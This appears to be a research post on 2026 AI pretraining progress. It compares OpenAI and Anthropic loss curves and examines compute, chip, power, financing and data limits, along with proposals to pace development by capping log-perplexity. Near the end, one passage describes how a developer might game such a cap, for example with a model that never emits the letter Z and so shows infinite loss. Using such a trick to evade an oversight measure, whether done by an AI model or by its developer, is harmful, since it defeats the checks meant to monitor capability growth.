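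Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The table adds some of the more precise values from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Release | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
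| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Internal model | unreleased (November 2026) | 0.732 | 2.08 |

These small differences add up over a stretch of text. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.143 lower per token than GPT-4o's, or 2.86 lower over a 20-token line of code. This means that Astra typically gives the line a programmer wrote a probability about 17 times higher than GPT-4o does.

Pachocki also says that a model started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. By extrapolation, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, but admits to not knowing what they will be. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI learned what a model could do at 0.76 only after it had one to observe.

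### How sharp the bend is

To measure the acceleration, Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, plotted by release date. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times faster. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the acceleration is roughly 4 to 10 times.

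The range is so wide because the ratio divides by a very small number. Much of the early decline comes from a single step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and o3, the loss fell by only 0.008 in two years, or 0.004 a year. The recent decline is about 40 times faster than that, but only three times faster than the pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, which was about 0.05 a year. The bend is easy to see, but "seven times" is a rough description of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no matching bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR hypothesis that could explain this, which is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

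### Three years of nearly flat loss

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, and o3's loss is only 0.002 lower. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI built all three on the same base model, perhaps with some extra training for o3. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that even GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

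A match this close across several products suggests that OpenAI reused the same base model, which would fit with its focus on reinforcement learning at the time. Equal losses don't prove this, because a developer could train a new, smaller model that is cheaper to run and reach the same loss by coincidence.

The chart plots a base model from 2024 at the release date of every product built on it, so the same pretraining run can appear as several points on a flat line. The line then reflects OpenAI's decisions about what to release as much as its ability to pretrain. For example, GPT-4.5 had a base loss of 0.876 in February 2025, but OpenAI withdrew it and went on releasing models with higher losses. In 2026, GPT-5.5 only got back to about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

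gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, uses this history to explain the whole bend. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. In about March 2026, right around the bend, a new base model code-named Spud put those improvements to use. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had far more chips than its earlier runs had used, so it could follow Spud with bigger runs. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually put the length of the largest runs at three or four months, so there was enough time for this.

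gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. It is a good null hypothesis, because it needs nothing unusual to have happened in 2026 except that OpenAI fixed its pretraining. But gw doesn't claim that it is definitely true, and the timeline relies partly on guesses about which products share a base.

The rival explanation is that research itself has sped up, probably because AI now does a growing share of it. The two explanations may both be partly right, but they predict different rates of decline. OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If the 2026 decline came mostly from clearing a backlog, it should slow to roughly that rate once the backlog runs out. If research is permanently faster, the loss should keep falling by about 0.156 a year.

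OpenAI's internal model has a loss of 0.732, so this can be tested fairly soon. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in another two and a half months at the recent pace, but would need more than nine months at the average pace. A loss of 0.70 in early 2027 would therefore count against the backlog being the whole explanation. If loss fell slowly over the year, that would be harder to interpret if developers had adopted the limits on loss that Pachocki proposes.

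One of Pachocki's remarks slightly favours the backlog explanation. AI had recently produced an avalanche of results in mathematics, and Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That suggests Pachocki doesn't regard the progress of 2026 as such an avalanche.

### Objections to the measurement

All of this assumes that the losses measure the same thing from one model to the next. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that there is little held-out data. Don't Worry About the Vase says an artefact is possible but unlikely.

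A small sample matters less here than in an opinion poll because every model predicts the same files. If OpenAI happened to pick unusually hard ones, all the losses would go up and the differences between models would stay much the same. Chance alone is also unlikely to produce a steady decline over several models in a row. The bigger danger is that the sample favours recent models. For example, if OpenAI's models helped write some of the code, later models trained on similar output might predict it unusually well.

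The change of tokenizer has a more definite effect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. A larger vocabulary usually splits a file into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens, a model no better than GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement of about 6%.

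If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its chart hides some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes the flat years look flatter than they were and exaggerates the bend. But this can't explain the large drop in loss in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again, this time to one that cuts text into smaller pieces.

Ord's other, more serious objection is that recent models train on more code, so they should predict code better even if they haven't improved at anything else. Patel and Han (2026) had the same problem when comparing training recipes from different years in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They decided that loss on a fixed dataset couldn't fairly compare models trained on different data, so they used ten benchmarks instead.

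Ivanov found some evidence that the choice of text doesn't matter much. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and the losses were adjusted for differences between tokenizers. Models that did well on one mixture generally did well on the others, and the choice of mixture barely changed the estimated link between loss and capability.

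This is only partly reassuring. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and such differences in size would make the three mixtures agree even if some developers had favoured code. Each mixture also combined three datasets. Ivanov found that individual datasets didn't always agree as closely, and OpenAI's test is one dataset from one company.

A gain from more code may not count as an artefact anyway. Raschka lists working out how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work that may still improve pretraining. A base model that has seen more code is a better starting point for an agent that fixes the online shop's delivery bug. The objection has more force for an agent that answers the shop's customers, because OpenAI's figures don't show whether its models also got better at predicting what an annoyed customer will write.

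### Anthropic's curve

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's losses. 机器之心 lists them. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
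| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic also seems to have reused a base model, since three versions of Sonnet have the same loss, but for eight months rather than years. Otherwise the loss fell steadily, by about 9% a year both from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview.

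机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downward in 2026, and the main support for this is the internal models. From Mythos Preview to the latest internal model, the loss fell at an annual rate of about 16%, close to double the earlier pace. But this compares a model on its release date with one that Anthropic hasn't released, which makes the decline look steeper than it was. Internal models are somewhat ahead of released ones. The one from August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later. Anthropic's progress may well have accelerated, but this is much less clear than it is for OpenAI.

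### Why the two series can't be compared directly

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. Fable 5.2's lower loss (0.237, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra) therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic has the better base model. One codebase might contain many repetitive configuration files, which are easy to predict, and the other more experimental code.

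The companies also use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two equally good models both give a function a total negative log-probability of 60. If one tokenizer splits the function into 80 tokens and the other splits it into 120, the losses per token are 0.75 and 0.50. Tokenizers would explain the whole gap between Astra and Fable only if Anthropic's produced more than three times as many tokens as OpenAI's. That seems unlikely, so the code itself probably differs a lot as well.

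Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the tokenizer problem. The companies would still need a shared test, preferably recent text that none of their models could have trained on, like the text in Ivanov's study.

oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even that needs some care, because a drop of 0.01 means much more on a curve at 0.24 than on one at 0.76. Percentages help, but they aren't a complete fix. Part of each loss is irreducible, and nobody knows how large that part is for either codebase.

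The changes in each company's pace can be roughly compared. OpenAI's loss fell by about 2% a year before the bend and by about 18% a year after it. Anthropic's rate of decline rose from about 9% a year to at most about 16%. The recent rates are fairly close, especially with the internal models included, but the earlier ones are far apart. So OpenAI may be unusual more for its slow years than for its fast one.

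This is the best evidence available for gw's account. Anthropic's researchers also had capable AI assistants in 2026. If such assistants were the main reason for OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, Anthropic's curve should have bent sharply too. Faster research may still have made a smaller contribution, and the recent internal models at both companies are consistent with that.

### Loss against compute

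The curves rule out one version of the plateau claim, that pretraining could not reduce the loss on OpenAI's code below about 0.90. The losses of GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3 were consistent with that limit, but later models brought the loss down to 0.761. For the claim to hold, measurement problems would have to account for nearly all of that drop, and similar problems would have to explain Anthropic's losses on a different codebase.

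Neither company's chart can show whether returns are diminishing, because that depends on how much compute each reduction in loss took, and the charts don't include training compute. Raschka therefore wants the same plot with compute on the horizontal axis. A falling curve could come from ever larger training runs with an unchanged recipe or from better recipes with the same compute.

GPT-4.5 provides a rough test of the two formulas. If it used ten times GPT-4's compute, as Ord estimates, that increase came with a drop in loss of 0.034, or about 4%. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law predicts a drop of 11%, while the Chinchilla formula predicts about 2% at this scale. Both formulas describe loss on web text, not on OpenAI's code, so the result doesn't strongly favour either one, but it does show that a tenfold increase in compute may reduce loss only slightly.

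From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by another 0.115. If each tenfold increase in compute still lowered the loss by only 0.034, achieving this with compute alone would have required an infeasible run, about 2,400 times the size of GPT-4.5's. Even under OpenAI's 2020 law, which predicts larger gains from compute, it would have taken about 17 times GPT-4.5's compute, or 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is three times the size of a run that Epoch's Josh You didn't expect before 2027. A single comparison is weak evidence, and GPT-4.5 may have been an unusually poor run. But unless the measurement is badly off, better training recipes and data probably account for a large part of the 2026 decline.

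Anthropic has been more open about this. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is at most about five times Ord's figure for GPT-4, from 2023. Kaplan adds that algorithms have improved so fast that total training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than its loss.

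Anthropic's falling loss is therefore compatible with Ord's argument, since poor returns to extra compute can go together with rapid progress in research.

Raschka's plot would help but wouldn't quite settle the question, because both the recipe and the compute change from one model to the next. A set of small and large models trained with each recipe would settle it, and the companies presumably have these models already. If they were plotted with one line per recipe, the slope of a line would show how much additional compute helps, and the distance between the lines would show how much the recipes have improved.

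## Whether training compute can keep growing

Better training recipes probably explain much of the recent fall in loss, but scaling laws still predict that running the same recipe with more compute will lower loss. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has been growing fivefold a year, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute can keep growing this fast only if training runs use a growing share of the world's chips.

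### The largest run so far

The largest training run with a public estimate is GPT-6 Astra's, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The record therefore less than doubled in the 14 months after Grok 4's release. Fivefold annual growth would have raised it 6.5-fold.

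Growth looks slow over a longer period too. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 47 times as much compute as training GPT-4 did three and a half years earlier, or about threefold growth a year. Astra's figure includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining compute probably grew more slowly. This fits Ord's estimate that frontier pretraining compute now grows less than threefold a year. But about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate, so a larger run may exist.

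A training run and the supply of chips can be compared in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that training achieves 40% of peak speed. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's run would have taken about 270,000 H100s for 100 days.

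Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. The run would therefore have used about 16% of OpenAI's chips for a little over three months, and a smaller share of the chips it had by mid-2026. OpenAI could have trained a much larger model by taking chips from its products and other research.

### How long training can outgrow supply

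By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Astra's 270,000 would be 1.4% of that. If training compute grew fivefold a year and chip supply grew 2.5-fold, that share would double every year and pass 50% after a little more than five years.

No single developer has half the world's chips, so the more immediate question is how much of the total the leading companies can get. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×. Their share would rise by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching 80% in about five.

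More recent figures shorten this timeline. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. If the two companies still quadrupled theirs every year, their share of the total would rise from 20% to 80% in a little over three years.

AI labs also compete with one another for chips. The median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the roughly 16 million probably running worldwide by then. If all five quadrupled their compute each year and the world total grew 2.6-fold, they would need every AI chip in the world by early 2028, so some of them will have to grow more slowly than OpenAI has.

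### More chips, better chips and longer runs

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using better chips or running them for longer. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* summarizes an Epoch AI study of the first two. The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips grew 1.6-fold and the performance of each chip grew by about the same factor.

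Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has also grown, by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Together, these factors give 3.5-fold annual growth rather than fivefold. The remaining factor of 1.4 could come from training across several clusters or from getting more useful work out of each chip. Part of the difference may not be real, because the studies cover different systems and years.

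Longer runs are the source of growth most likely to end soon. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts earlier, it has more time to train, but it commits itself to older chips and an older recipe. Epoch AI assumes that the chips available for a given price improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these make a day of training 4.05 times as productive for each year the developer waits. In a simple version of the calculation, a run that lasts *L* years is worth

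L / 4.05^L

which is highest when L = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.71 years. That is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate.

| Length of run | Value compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 80% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Extending a training run from 4 months to 8.6 more than doubles its compute but makes it only 26% more valuable, because the longer run uses an older recipe. This curve is quite flat near the top, so developers would lose little by stopping well before the limit.

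Epoch AI expects run lengths to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the largest runs now last three or four months, as outsiders usually assume, the later part of that range seems more likely. At 1.4-fold growth a year, run lengths would take until early 2029 to grow from four months to 8.6. But faster research lowers the limit. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the best length would be only 4.6 months, and some developers may already be close to that.

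Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, or by a factor of 46 instead of 125 over three years. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over more data centres, but either approach would make them reach the other limits sooner.

### Power and data centres

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power capacity tripled each year while computing power quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt. Three more years of tripling would bring OpenAI to 51 gigawatts at the end of 2028, almost 4% of the US generating capacity that Dean projects for 2027. OpenAI itself expects slower growth, to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a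 year.

Individual sites are already large enough for much bigger training runs. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in 18 days, or complete one five and a half times as large in 100 days.

The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (Cottier, 2026). That pace will probably slow. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about 2.5 times Colossus 2's current capacity. That much growth in 14 months would be a doubling time of nearly 11 months. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so developers who want an even larger one in late 2028 have to start on it now.

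Power therefore doesn't seem to prevent the next few increases in the size of training runs. It becomes a harder limit when several companies each want tens of gigawatts.

### Chips, and who gets to use them

In 2025, Dean's forecast identified two bottlenecks in chip production: advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the stacked high-bandwidth memory itself. Dean expected these to limit growth in the number of chips to 1.65-fold a year. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, the total computing power supplied would grow about 2.2-fold a year. After 2027, Dean expected a shortage of processor wafers to slow growth in chip numbers to about 1.25-fold a year and total growth to 1.7-fold.

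Actual supply has grown somewhat faster than this so far. Epoch AI found signs that sales growth may be slowing further, but they are not statistically significant, and the data don't yet include NVIDIA's new Rubin generation. NVIDIA also isn't the only source of chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, though one quarter is not enough to establish a trend.

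Developers also need chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for training. OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 to serve its products. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Agents add to this demand because each one reads and writes so many tokens. A developer that reserves a million chips for pretraining gives up the money customers would pay to rent them today.

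Larger models add to this problem after training. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that companies such as OpenAI will need NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra systems to serve models as large as the pretraining compute available in 2026 would justify. NVIDIA has announced these systems for 2027, but Nesov expects most of the build-out to happen only in 2029. A developer might have enough chips to train such a model earlier and still choose a smaller one that it can afford to offer to everybody.

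### Paying for it

The cost of frontier training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys has improved by about 1.5-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows a little over fivefold a year, which agrees with its observed growth.

At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, GPT-6 Astra's training run would have cost $1.3 billion. If costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a record run would cost about $16 billion in 2028 and $56 billion in 2029. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. The 2029 run alone would cost more than Anthropic now spends in a year on all its compute, including the compute used to serve customers.

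Revenue has helped pay for this. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, so compute took up more than half of it. The company has also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

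Borrowing fills part of the gap. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The supply of chips therefore depends on lenders' confidence as well as on the usefulness of AI. If lenders lost confidence, developers could have trouble expanding even while their models improved.

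Epoch AI estimated industry-wide capital spending on AI at almost $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1% of world output. Once the leading developers are using most of the world's compute, their compute could keep growing fourfold a year only if this spending more than doubled annually. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

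### Limits that developers or governments might choose

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, one possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities near a loss of 0.70. If that were the first limit, OpenAI would reach it in early 2027 at the recent pace.

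A limit on loss has an important advantage over a limit on compute because it also accounts for better training recipes, which let a developer build a stronger model without exceeding a compute limit. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity, which is calculated from loss, for roughly this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

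The main weakness is that a base model's loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. It also summarizes two of Anthropic's concerns, that companies would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder despite its alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods.

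Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worry about those unused methods too. If a developer later broke the agreement, or the limit was relaxed, the developer could apply them all at once and quickly catch up with the old trend. They also think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build smarter systems without crossing the limit.

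Larsen and colleagues give an example of how a company might cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token containing it, so its measured loss on ordinary text is infinite, no matter how capable the model is. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from a legitimate change of tokenizer or training objective. They support the proposal anyway, because a delay would be useful and developers could improve the rules later. They would prefer a version that also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

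Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a different kind of delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would slow research that relies on the new model, but companies could continue pretraining with their existing tools. The plan would also let the government block risky training, which would affect pretraining more directly.

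Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would also let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which by itself wouldn't prevent the company from training a larger one. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those limits could restrict pretraining, depending on how officials measured capability, but most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. The third, the FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards.

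Pachocki's limit is the only proposal here aimed specifically at pretraining. It would also make additional pretraining compute less valuable, because a developer at the limit could use more chips to make its models cheaper but not to lower their loss. Developers would probably use many of those chips for reinforcement learning and running agents instead.

### Forecasts for 2028 to 2030

According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Timelines*, Epoch AI has forecast that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030. That is about 210 times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. The next table shows what different growth rates would imply, starting from Astra's run in September 2026.

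| Annual growth | Basis | Largest run in September 2028 (FLOP) | Date of a 2 × 10²⁹ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | Trend since 2020 | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | early 2030 |
| 3.6× | Same trend without longer runs | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | late 2030 |
| 2.5× | Growth in chip sales | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | mid-2032 |
| 1.7× | Record since Grok 4 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | about 2036 |

The forecast covers what will be feasible, not what companies will do. Colossus 2 could already support a training run several times larger than Astra's, so slow growth in the largest training run doesn't refute the forecast. But to complete a run of the forecast size by 2030, developers would need to return to near the old trend after more than a year well below it.

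Dean's forecast of April 2025 covers only the period to the end of 2027, but enough time has passed to check some of it.

| | Dean's forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips worldwide, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2025 | $16 billion | about $16 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | about $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
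| AI data-centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | almost $1 trillion |
| Largest run finished by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |

Dean correctly forecast the number of chips and, if anything, underestimated spending, but the compute forecast for the largest training run was eight times too high. Even GPT-6 Astra, released seven months later, used less than a quarter of the compute Dean expected by February.

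The difference comes from how companies use their chips. Dean assumed that the leading company would use 40% of its compute for large training runs and only a few percent for research experiments. But Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and its products used half of all its compute in 2025. OpenAI also chose a smaller training run for GPT-5. Forecasts that infer the size of the largest model directly from the number of chips can therefore be far off even when the number of chips is right.

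Predictions about individual sites have done better so far. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month. He expected Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026. At its current size, Colossus 2 could do about 75 a month. Lee expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to reach 225 a month by the end of 2027, enough for a run of more than 10²⁸ FLOP in three months.

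The period around 2029 is harder to predict because Epoch AI thinks the leading developers could then run out of room to increase their share of the world's compute. Epoch doesn't assume that progress would stop at that point, because even if spending stopped rising, new chips would add to the old ones for several years and each generation would do more per dollar. But compute would grow much more slowly, and developers would have to get more of their improvement from research.

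## Whether the supply of training data will hold

Larger training runs need more text as well as more chips. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best amount of data grows as the square root of compute, so four times the compute calls for twice as much text. People call the expected shortage the data wall.

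### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which starts with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per average page and about four bytes per token, those pages hold around 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

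Epoch AI counts only 10% to 40% of web text as usable, because much of it is poor training material. It also treats training on the same text several times as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. After these two adjustments, Epoch AI estimates an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training sets had reached about 10 trillion tokens by then and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, developers would use up the stock of training data between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, with training runs of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If they overtrained their models by a factor of five, they would run out about a year sooner.

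Demand seems to have grown more slowly than that, at least among developers who publish their figures. The table uses the technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), *Kimi K2* (2025), *Motif 3* (2026), *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion |
| Beam | 23.8 trillion |
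| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion |
| LLM-jp-4 | 10.5 trillion |
| A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion |

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year, they would have reached about 86 trillion tokens by 2026, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is less than half that size. Growth between the two models was only about 1.5-fold a year.

Leading closed models may use much more data. A compute-optimal run with GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 56 trillion tokens, and a run with the same compute but five times as many tokens per parameter would need about 125 trillion. These figures are somewhat too high for Astra's pretraining, because its compute total includes reinforcement learning.

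### When one pass is no longer enough

Epoch AI's estimates imply that the indexed web could provide between 51 trillion and 204 trillion usable tokens if none were repeated in training. If training sets grew 1.5-fold a year from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, they would reach the lower figure in 2027 and the upper one around the end of 2030. At the older rate of 2.4-fold a year, they would pass both by mid-2028.

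One pass over the best text already provides too little training data. The startup Reflection, which developed Beam, had 13.7 trillion unique tokens and trained on them 1.7 times on average. It used its code 2.3 times and its science and mathematics 2.1 times. Stricter filters leave far less text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered dataset, keeps only about 3.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek would have needed almost nine passes over it to reach 33 trillion tokens.

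### What a repeated token is worth

Research on repetition usually starts from experiments that Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) first released in 2023. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, and found that four passes over the same data gave almost the same loss as an equal amount of fresh data. Their formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text can replace is

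D_eff = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

where *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* the number of passes after the first, and *R\** a fitted constant. If *R\** is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique data, ten are worth 7.8 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

The formula has an important flaw, which is that more passes can never make a model worse. When Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters repeatedly on 200 million tokens, its loss on new text eventually rose. It was overfitting, or learning the particular training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to other text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore use the ordinary Chinchilla formula and add a penalty, which in its simplest form is

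P × R × N/U

where *N* is the number of parameters and *P* a fitted constant. A large model with little unique text pays the most for each extra pass.

This changes how a developer should use a fixed compute budget. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the optimum under the older formula was 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, which gave a perplexity of 19.3. Under the fullest version of the new law, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which lowered the perplexity to 17.7.

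Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that the best number of training passes over a fixed pool of text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. When the pool grew along with the model, the best number hardly changed.

They also found that a token in the second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about five passes for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for a model trained on 300, which helps developers who overtrain. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan et al., 2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result, that how many times a dataset can safely be repeated depends on its size and distribution.

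Developers also have to be careful about how they repeat data. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* reports that repeating a moderately sized part of the data many times harms a model more than repeating a large part a few times or a small part very many times.

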